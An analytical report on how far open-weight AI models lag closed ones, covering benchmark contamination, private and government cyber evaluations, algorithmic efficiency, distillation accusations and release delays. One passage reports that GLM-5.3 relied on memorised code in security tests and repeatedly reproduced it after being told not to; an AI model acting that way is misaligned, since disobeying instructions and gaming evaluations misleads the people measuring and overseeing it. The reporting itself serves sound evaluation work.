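Indexes put open models three to four months behind closed ones, but many of the underlying tests are public, so developers can read the questions in advance. Testers who keep their questions private and government agencies that write their own have mostly found a longer lag.

### Why published tests favour followers

Language models train on text from the web, which includes questions from public benchmarks, often with solutions. A model can therefore train on the answers even if its developer did not intend to cheat. DeepSeek tried to filter such material out of R1's training data but could not catch paraphrases.

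A follower gains more from public tests than the leader does because it trains later. When a landmark model comes out, a new test may have been online for only a few weeks. By the time a rival finishes training, people have posted worked answers and built practice sets that resemble the test. The follower also knows which tests the leader quoted at launch, so it can train on similar tasks and, if it has several versions of its model, release the one that scores best.

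Irregular, a company that tests AI models' computer security skills, asked GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released as an open model in August 2026, to find deliberate flaws in open-source programs. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some runs the code provided an early clue, and in others it only supported something the model had already found. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code is in the model's parameters. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did.

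Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too. Memorised material therefore raises scores on both sides, and distorts a comparison only if one side was trained on more of it.

If the questions stay private, models can't memorise them, but developers can still train on similar tasks. Questions are also harder to keep private when testing closed models. A tester can run an open model on its own machines, but has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a closed one.

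### Seventeen benchmarks

In 2026 the people who run WeirdML, the test of machine-learning code mentioned earlier, measured the gap on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, R1 crossed several thresholds that o1-preview had crossed 4.3 months earlier. If the same closed and open models were the first of their kind to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair counted once. This produced about 110 measurements, each dated to the release of the open model.

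Open models were eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew on both kinds of test.

Leaked questions may not explain the difference of about four months, because the two groups of benchmarks also test different things. The public group includes MMLU, GPQA Diamond and a set of school mathematics problems, while the private group includes METR's time horizons, research-level mathematics and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. When the WeirdML team sorted the benchmarks by subject, the gap was largest for reasoning, and all three reasoning benchmarks were private. Open models may lag further on those benchmarks because the questions are private or because the models are worse at that kind of task.

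The scores also vary in quality. One organisation ran every model in the same way on six of the 17 benchmarks, three public and three private. Four other public benchmarks, including MMLU, rely largely on scores that developers reported or outsiders submitted.

Few benchmarks have been run on every important model, so the first model on record to cross a threshold may not have been the first in reality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether it plausibly was, and wrote almost all the code. The team overruled Claude in several cases, always to include a measurement Claude had rejected. A closed model therefore helped decide which data counted in a comparison of closed and open models. The team published the reasons for each decision.

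The method is also subject to a winner's curse. Suppose ten closed models and one open model could all solve half of a benchmark, and each measured score has a random error of about three points. The open model would score 50% on average, while the best of the ten closed models would score about 54.6%, nearly a whole threshold higher, just because there were more of them. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so closed models tend to cross thresholds too early.

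Protecting private questions creates another problem. To avoid sending them to a Chinese developer's own service, testers often run the open model through an outside hosting company that promises not to keep data. These companies sometimes run the model with faults that lower its scores and are hard to detect.

Both effects make the gap look larger than it is. So does any advantage closed developers had from seeing private questions. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and ARC-AGI's testers send its semi-private questions to developers' services. Eight to ten months is therefore more likely to overstate the gap in test scores than to understate it. The WeirdML team speculates that the gap on real work is larger, because big closed laboratories have more paying customers to learn from and focus less on benchmarks. Epoch AI's furniture test gives this some support. Few developers are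 likely to train for it, and open models were about seven months behind on it, while the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

METR's time horizons are one of the private benchmarks, yet Mozilla used them to estimate a lag of only 4.4 months. A reader of the WeirdML analysis noted that METR last measured a Chinese model in November 2025, when a version of Kimi K2 had a time horizon of 58 minutes, level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months earlier, in February 2025.

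Both figures can be right, because they refer to different levels of ability. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's estimate is for tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and that in its fitted trends open models' horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5. On those trends, the lag shrinks by 1.6 months with each doubling. Going back from ten hours to one hour gives

$$4.4 + (5.5 - 3.9) \times \log_2 10 \approx 9.7 \text{ months}$$

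which is close to the lag of Kimi K2. Mozilla's 4.4 months therefore depends on open models keeping up their faster growth beyond one hour.

### Artificial Analysis hides more of its index

On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of its Intelligence Index. Tests with private questions or held-out answers made up 60% of the new index by weight, the first time they had been a majority. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader under the old version. Under the new version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, a gap of 12 points.

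The overnight change in the index doesn't isolate the effect of public questions, even though the models stayed the same, because Artificial Analysis also changed the tasks. It dropped three tests, added two and made three others harder or cleaner. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, reports that tasks requiring a model to work through many steps with tools now count for much more.

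The index is a weighted average, so one can estimate how much each test contributes to the gap. The scores are from Artificial Analysis, except Kimi K3.1 Pro's FrontierCode score, which is from IT之家.

| Test | Weight | Questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | public | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
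| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | public | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software changes) | 15% | private | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | private | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |
| Five other tests together | 50% | mixed | | | about 0.5 points |

The two public tests account for nearly seven of the 12 points and the two private ones for less than five, so hidden questions cannot be the main cause of the wider gap. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so developers had less time to train for it even though its tasks are public. HLE-Diamond is a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, which had been public for well over a year, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still got little more than half of Claude Opus 5.5's score on it.

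Kimi K3.1 Pro's result on Terminal-Bench 4.0 does fit the idea that followers do best on familiar public tests. It scored 67%, the highest of any model, on this public test, which Artificial Analysis kept from the old version of its index. A better-controlled experiment would replace public questions with private ones of the same type and difficulty and change nothing else in the index.

The 12-point gap was to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI did not release until 4 November. Among models whose weights were already public, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led with 32 points, 26 behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36. Artificial Analysis reported the next day that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place, which widened both gaps.

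These scores are for each model's highest setting. At its lowest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 and cost $0.98 per task instead of $10.04. Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore 12 points behind Anthropic's model at its highest setting and 11 points ahead of it at its lowest. On the index that Artificial Analysis built to follow progress over time, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind when its weights came out.

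### The American government's tests of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American government's standards agency, tests Chinese models against American ones. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when Z.ai released it on 16 June. It rated the model's overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That makes the overall lag about six months and the cyber lag about four.

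CAISI combines its benchmarks with the same kind of statistical method as the ECI, on a scale that works like Elo ratings.

For software, CAISI used a public test and one of its own. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix reported problems in well-known open-source programs. In PortBench, which CAISI has not published, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks the new version passes.

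| Test (%) | Questions | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | public | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | private | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | public | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | public | 21.4 | none | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (cyber) | public | 39.3 | about 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

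GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, the public software test, and 36 behind on PortBench, the private one. Percentage points are a poor way to compare these gaps because a score near the top of a test has less room to rise. GPT-5.5's odds of passing were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench Verified and about 5 times on PortBench. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model that spring, the ratios were 2.8 and 5.6. But Claude Opus 4.8's ratio was 2.2 on both tests, so its lead over GLM-5.2 was no larger on the private test.

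Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 in coding. On the public Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored within a point of Opus 4.7, according to Mozilla figures reported by Tom's Hardware. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which it calls uncontaminated. The scores are compatible with both claims. PortBench also requires a model to build a whole program, so GLM-5.2's weakness there may come partly from the length of the task.

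CAISI avoided the hosting problem by downloading the weights and running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. To check the set-up, it reproduced two of the scores Z.ai had published. It also used the wording Z.ai recommends for mathematics questions; the scores were 5–10% lower without it. For the ability tests, it ran the American models with their outer safety filters switched off, so those scores are for versions the public couldn't use.

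Outsiders cannot check PortBench for mistakes, because CAISI keeps it private. CAISI also belongs to a government that is competing with China, and it chose which tests to combine. Even so, its estimate that GLM-5.2 is six months behind is not unusually harsh. That gap is longer than the 3.4 months that *How far behind is open-source AI?* found for the same model on the Artificial Analysis index, but shorter than the eight to ten months on private benchmarks.

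### Cyber tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that open models lagged four to seven months behind closed ones. The lag had been six to ten months in unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

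AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and each model had five attempts at each task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models were still comparable to the same closed models when AISI gave every model 20 times as many tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

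The second kind is a simulated company network in which the model must complete a long chain of steps on its own. The main one has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier.

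AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open models, so their measured lag is probably slightly too long. The simulated networks have no defenders, so the results do not show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

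GLM-5.2 has now had its lag estimated in several ways, and the estimates differ by a factor of two:

| Measurement | Closed model at the same level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, all tests | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
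| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

GLM-5.3 came out in August, two months after GLM-5.2, but its measured lag was no shorter. On 16 October Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI that covers only cyber tests. This does not establish that the gap had grown since AISI's tests, because AISI and Epoch AI used different tasks. If Epoch AI measured the lag up to October rather than to the August release, about two months of it would be time since the release.

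Anthropic's own tests were more favourable to GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded completely in 50 of 410 attempts on the public ExploitBench, while Claude Mythos Preview, about four months older, succeeded in 56. A difference of six could easily be chance. On one of Anthropic's private tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Anthropic sells closed models and was arguing that GLM-5.3's release was dangerous, so it had a reason to stress the model's strength. ExploitBench is also only one test, and Epoch AI's broader measure gives a longer lag.

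An earlier estimate falls in the same range. In April 2026 the firm Lyptus Research measured AI models' cyber abilities with METR's time-horizon method, using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The best models' horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the open models' horizon was about half as long.

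Lyptus also found that models do much better when they are allowed more computation. GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the measured rate of progress, that increase is worth

$$5.7 \times \log_2 \frac{10.5}{3.1} \approx 10 \text{ months}$$

A tester could therefore nearly triple the apparent lag by giving the closed model the larger budget and the open model the smaller one. AISI gave both models the same budget.

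### Closed rivals in April 2026

The gap between the leading closed developers was much shorter. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing, first from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a few weeks later from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI is very unlikely to have built GPT-5.5 in response, because training and testing a model of that size takes months. The two companies were probably working towards the same level of ability at the same time, which Rethink Priorities would call multiple discovery.

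Whether GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview depends on the test. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 led by 70.5% to 65.6% on CTF Archive Diamond, a set of security puzzles, so OpenAI needed a few weeks to match Anthropic on that test. GPT-5.5 was well behind on ExploitBench, by 40.7% to 57.2%.

The lag of four to seven months that AISI found does not cover the advances of April, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 equalled came out in November 2025 and February 2026. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match those advances as quickly.

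## What followers spent and what they copied

Whether open models match the closed models of April 2026 depends partly on the cost of doing so. Followers have usually spent less than the leader. Meta's final training run for OPT-175B cost about a seventh of GPT-3's, KataGo used about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computing, and DeepSeek added reasoning to its base model for $294,000. Some of the saving came from better methods that any developer could eventually have used, and the rest came from copying, which is possible only after another developer has gone first.

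### Less compute for the same result

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked it for image recognition and found that by 2019 a developer could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, with 44 times less compute. By the usual rule of thumb, chips also improved about elevenfold over the same period. The two gains multiply, so the same result became nearly 500 times cheaper.

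That measures progress in catching up, because it starts from a result that somebody has already achieved. Progress at the frontier is how much the best models improve through better methods, with compute held constant. It is harder to measure, because it requires knowing how well the methods of 2012 would have worked with the compute of 2019, and nobody trained such a model. Researchers instead train small models with the old methods and extrapolate. The two rates can differ a good deal, because a follower, unlike the leader, can train on the leader's outputs and knows from the start that the result is possible.

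### Three, six or sixty times a year

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. The common figure of a threefold efficiency gain each year comes from this result. It covers only pre-training (the initial training on text), so it misses most of the gains from reinforcement learning.

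*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* arrives at about six times a year. It assumes that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ as

$$C = k\log F + b$$

where $k$ is the benefit of more compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. With $\Delta b = 0.297$ and $k = 0.168$, that is

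$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9$$

Estimating $k$ requires models that differ in size but share a recipe, and only three families, all Meta's Llama models, had enough public data. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20 times. Including the error within each family widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50 times a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the well-known estimates. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI researcher Aaron Scher took 13 score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each level, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year.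 An average weighted by how much he trusted each line gives about 60-fold. His best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from two to 200.

The individual lines are noisy, with one falling about twofold a year and another 30,000-fold. The steepest begins with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less about a week later, which is too short a time for methods to improve tenfold. A commenter under the post argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Scher removed both, and the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44. The commenter withdrew the point but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers train newer models harder for the benchmarks and reasoning models use more compute to answer. Both agreed that three times a year was too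 low an estimate for catching up.

As a simpler check, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model came out 7.5 months later, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher. A tenfold reduction in 7.5 months is about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and costs more to run. Without that reasoning, the two base models score about the same.

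Other estimates fall between these figures. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of ten times a year, with an 80% interval from two to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes the range as three to 60.

### How long a smaller laboratory would wait

Suppose a leader trains a landmark model with $10^{26}$ FLOP and a rival can afford only $10^{25}$. If the rival does nothing but wait until methods are good enough, and the compute required falls by a factor of $r$ each year, it waits

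$$t = 12 \times \frac{\log 10}{\log r} \text{ months}$$

The rival's budget will probably grow too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The last column of the table assumes that the rival keeps up that pace.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Wait with a fixed budget | Wait if the budget grows fivefold a year |
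|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 25 months | 10 months |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 15 months | 8 months |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 10 months | 6 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 5 months |

Even the shortest wait is longer than the four-month lag Epoch AI found for open models in early 2026. One likely reason is that the gap in training compute is smaller than tenfold. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, but that is total spending, and the gap between single training runs seems to be narrower. If the gap were threefold and efficiency improved 16-fold a year, a rival with a fixed budget would wait just under five months.

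DeepSeek-R1 came 130 days after o1 and used about a tenth of the training compute, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for R1 and its speculative guess of $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1. Those figures imply an efficiency gain of more than 600 times a year, far out of line with the rest of the table. But the guess for o1 assumes that nearly all the compute went into its base model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. DeepSeek's own base model, V3, passed GPT-4o on the ECI about seven and a half months later, which works out at roughly 40 times a year, the same as for the Qwen pair. DeepSeek had therefore been catching up on the compute-heavy part since before o1 existed, and after September 2024 it had to add only the reasoning stage, which takes little compute.

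All this assumes that better methods help small and large laboratories equally, and they may not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), moving from the LSTM, the standard network for text before 2017, to a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If the saving keeps growing with scale, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute gains less from the same published method. The paper's largest experiments used only $10^{18}$ FLOP, though, so any figure for modern models is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude.

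*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) points partly the other way. It finds that the compute needed fell most for abilities well below the frontier, by a factor of up to 8,000. But improvements that all developers shared account for a factor of only 7.5, while differences between developers reached a factor of 61. A laboratory that just waited would get the shared improvements. To get the rest, it would need unusually good methods and data of its own, or access to another developer's.

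### Three routes for laboratories with less compute

Epoch AI describes three ways in which a laboratory short of compute could make up the difference:

- **Better methods.** The laboratory invents techniques or prepares data faster than its richer rivals.
- **Replication.** It rebuilds the leader's techniques from papers, hints, or people who have changed jobs.
- **Use of the leader's outputs.** It trains on text that the leader's model has written.

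A follower can overtake the leader only with better methods. Replication and training on the leader's outputs both need something the leader has already made, so they can close a gap but not reverse it, although a laboratory that has caught up has a better chance of overtaking later. Each of these three approaches narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

Epoch AI doubts that smaller laboratories have an advantage in finding better methods. DeepSeek produced GRPO under tight limits on compute, and such limits push researchers towards efficiency. But most of a laboratory's compute goes on experiments, so laboratories with more compute can test more ideas. The Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

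Followers do replicate landmark results, and RoseTTAFold is one of Epoch AI's examples. Epoch AI reads its score off a published chart as about 80 on a measure of structural similarity, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2, and says it used roughly half the training compute. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt a reasoning model within two weeks of o1's announcement. If it is true, the time between o1 and rivals' public releases overstates how long the idea took to spread. But even a follower that learned everything on the day of release would still have to train a model, perhaps for three months. Leaders can also copy followers just as easily, especially followers that publish.

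### Training on another model's answers

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" network to copy the probabilities that a larger "teacher" network gives to every possible answer. If the teacher gives 70% to one word and 25% to another, the student learns both numbers, which is more than it would learn from the right word alone. An outsider using a closed model through an API usually sees only the finished text, and most people now call training on that text distillation too.

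Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek trained its small distilled models on 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI puts at about 4 billion tokens, little more than a hundredth of the text used to train GPT-3. Distillation can also greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, as does nearly every published figure for a follower's compute.

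### The accusations

OpenAI said in early 2025, after R1's release, that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek might have distilled its models. In a February 2026 memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. CNN's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on the memo. DeepSeek's R1 paper had earlier denied deliberately adding OpenAI's answers to the base model's training data. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* noted that American companies such as OpenAI had not explained their accusations in detail.

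Anthropic did give details. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, it accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer vision |
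| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses and account records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the collection was still happening. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. Anthropic described these records without publishing them, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. CNN asked all three companies for comment and printed no reply.

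The number of exchanges varies too much among the three laboratories to support a single conclusion. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1, while MiniMax's 13 million could have made a real difference to a model's later training. Anthropic claims that the progress of such laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models but does not estimate how much. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports and uses this claim to argue for them.

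On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had already accused. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then attributed to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

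On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot as well. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI saw the campaign begin on 1 July, recorded up to 16,000 suspicious requests on 24 and 25 July, and had stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI tied a core group of the users to Moonshot but was unsure about the others. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the busiest days came too late to have helped that model, though they could have helped its successor. American critics had called K3 a product of distillation in July, but several researchers replied that evidence was lacking and pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

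A late-October report about the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation* notes that the claim came from anonymous sources and that nobody had published technical evidence for it. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation.

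### How much time distillation saves

No published experiment settles how much time a follower saves by training on the leader's outputs. A good one would have a single developer train the same model twice, with and without those outputs, and record when each version reached the leader's score. Existing comparisons measure savings in compute or data instead.

Epoch AI gathered several estimates of how much compute distillation saves. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the pre-training compute needed for a given score fell several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by orders of magnitude on MATH. This difference suggests that the gain depends heavily on what the distillation examples cover. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper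 limit on distillation's contribution. Epoch AI concludes that a follower might reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold.

At the six-times-a-year rate, which excludes distilled models, a sixfold saving in compute is very roughly equivalent to a year, and a threefold saving to about seven months. Both are longer than the entire lag now measured for open models, which suggests that distillation could explain much of their closeness. It does not show that distillation does, because a lack of compute may not be what held followers back.

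Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks a large part of the steady catch-up probably comes from distillation. But in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. Epoch AI agrees that followers will need to do their own reinforcement learning.

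In October 2026, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If followers depended on Claude, their lag should have grown. But according to IBTimes UK, the laboratories turned to OpenAI's models instead, so their supply never stopped and the effect of losing it went untested. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had presented in October, was only 64 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out on 4 November.

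### Could the follower have got there alone?

A follower that used the leader's outputs still counts as having matched the result, but this is poor evidence that it could have done so alone. Epoch AI notes that distillation lowers the compute needed to reach a level an existing model has reached, but does not let a developer go higher on the same budget.

Followers differed in how much they relied on the leaders' models. Tencent, Facebook and the Baker laboratory had no access to DeepMind's models, so their intervals show what capable rivals could do with a published method or a few hints. OpenFold trained partly on AlphaFold 2's predictions. R1 falls between these cases because its reinforcement learning did not need o1's outputs, but its base model had trained on some answers from OpenAI's models. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much those answers helped.

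Most followers would probably have matched the leaders eventually without copying, since the compute required falls every year. Access to the leader's model changes when they catch up, but nobody has measured by how much. This would matter most if a developer offered its best model only to selected customers, a possibility Epoch AI raises. Rivals would then have far fewer outputs to train on, so lags measured while leading models were on general sale could underestimate how long such a model would stay unmatched.

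## Why catch-up intervals may look shorter than they really are

Most catch-up intervals are measured between public dates, so when a leader delays making a finished model public, its rivals look faster than they were. Some counting methods, such as leaving out results that nobody has matched, also shorten the measured interval, while other biases lengthen it.

### Release delays on both sides

A developer's release delay is the time between the internal date of a result and its public date. The follower's real distance behind the leader is the interval between the two internal dates, which is

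$$I = P + d_L - d_F$$

where $P$ is the interval between the public dates, $d_L$ is the leader's release delay and $d_F$ is the follower's. If both developers waited equally long, the delays cancel and the public interval is right. If the leader waited longer, the public interval is too short.

For three pairs there is enough information to fill in the formula, at least roughly. The figures are in months.

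| Leader and follower | Public interval | Leader's delay | Follower's delay | Internal interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo | 6.4 | about 6 | under 1 | about 12 |
| GPT-3, Gopher | 18 | at least 4 | 12 | at least 10 |
| GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | 11.7 | 7.2 | 2 to 9 | 10 to 17 |

Public dates make Facebook look twice as fast as it was. They make DeepMind look much slower than it was, because DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year.

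According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. The report doesn't give the exact day, so the delay until the model's release on 14 March 2023 was between 195 and 225 days. Cloutier and colleagues use 218 days, or 7.2 months.

Anthropic's delay is harder to estimate. The closest evidence is an online discussion, *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues*, about a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had apparently indicated that the company finished training one of its Claude models nine to twelve months earlier. One participant calculated that Anthropic had kept the model internal for two, five, six or nine months, depending on which model and which stage of training Amodei meant. The comment does not mention Claude 3 Opus, so the range is only a rough guide.

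If Anthropic finished Claude 3 Opus two months before releasing it, it was $11.7 + 7.2 - 2 \approx 17$ months behind OpenAI. If the delay was nine months, it was about 10 months behind. But then Anthropic would have finished Claude 3 Opus in June 2023, a month before it released the much weaker Claude 2, which seems unlikely. A delay of six months or less is more plausible, and would make the internal interval at least 13 months. The public interval of just under twelve months is therefore probably one to five months too short.

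It is also ambiguous when training "finished". OpenAI kept testing and improving GPT-4 after August 2022, and the discussion participant took August to be the end of pre-training. OpenAI may not have had a model as good as the released GPT-4 until some months later. In that case, its real release delay was shorter than 7.2 months, and its lead was shorter too.

### Models held back in 2026

According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the first early version into internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, gave it to a small number of partners for defensive security work, and said it would not release it generally. It was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making that model generally available.

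The delay before partners received the model was at most 42 days, and probably less for the version that outside testers measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that the early version was much weaker than the April one. It also puts the April version about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, compared with two to three months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the model Anthropic held back was unusually far ahead.

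How long an open model takes to match Claude Mythos Preview depends heavily on the starting date. In CAISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Moonshot AI reports 74.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November. CAISI and Moonshot AI may have used different set-ups, so the comparison is illustrative and doesn't confirm a match.

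| Clock starts | Days until 4 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic puts an early version into internal use, 24 February | 253 |
| Anthropic announces the model and gives it to partners, 7 April | 211 |
| Anthropic puts Claude Fable 5 on general sale, 9 June | 148 |

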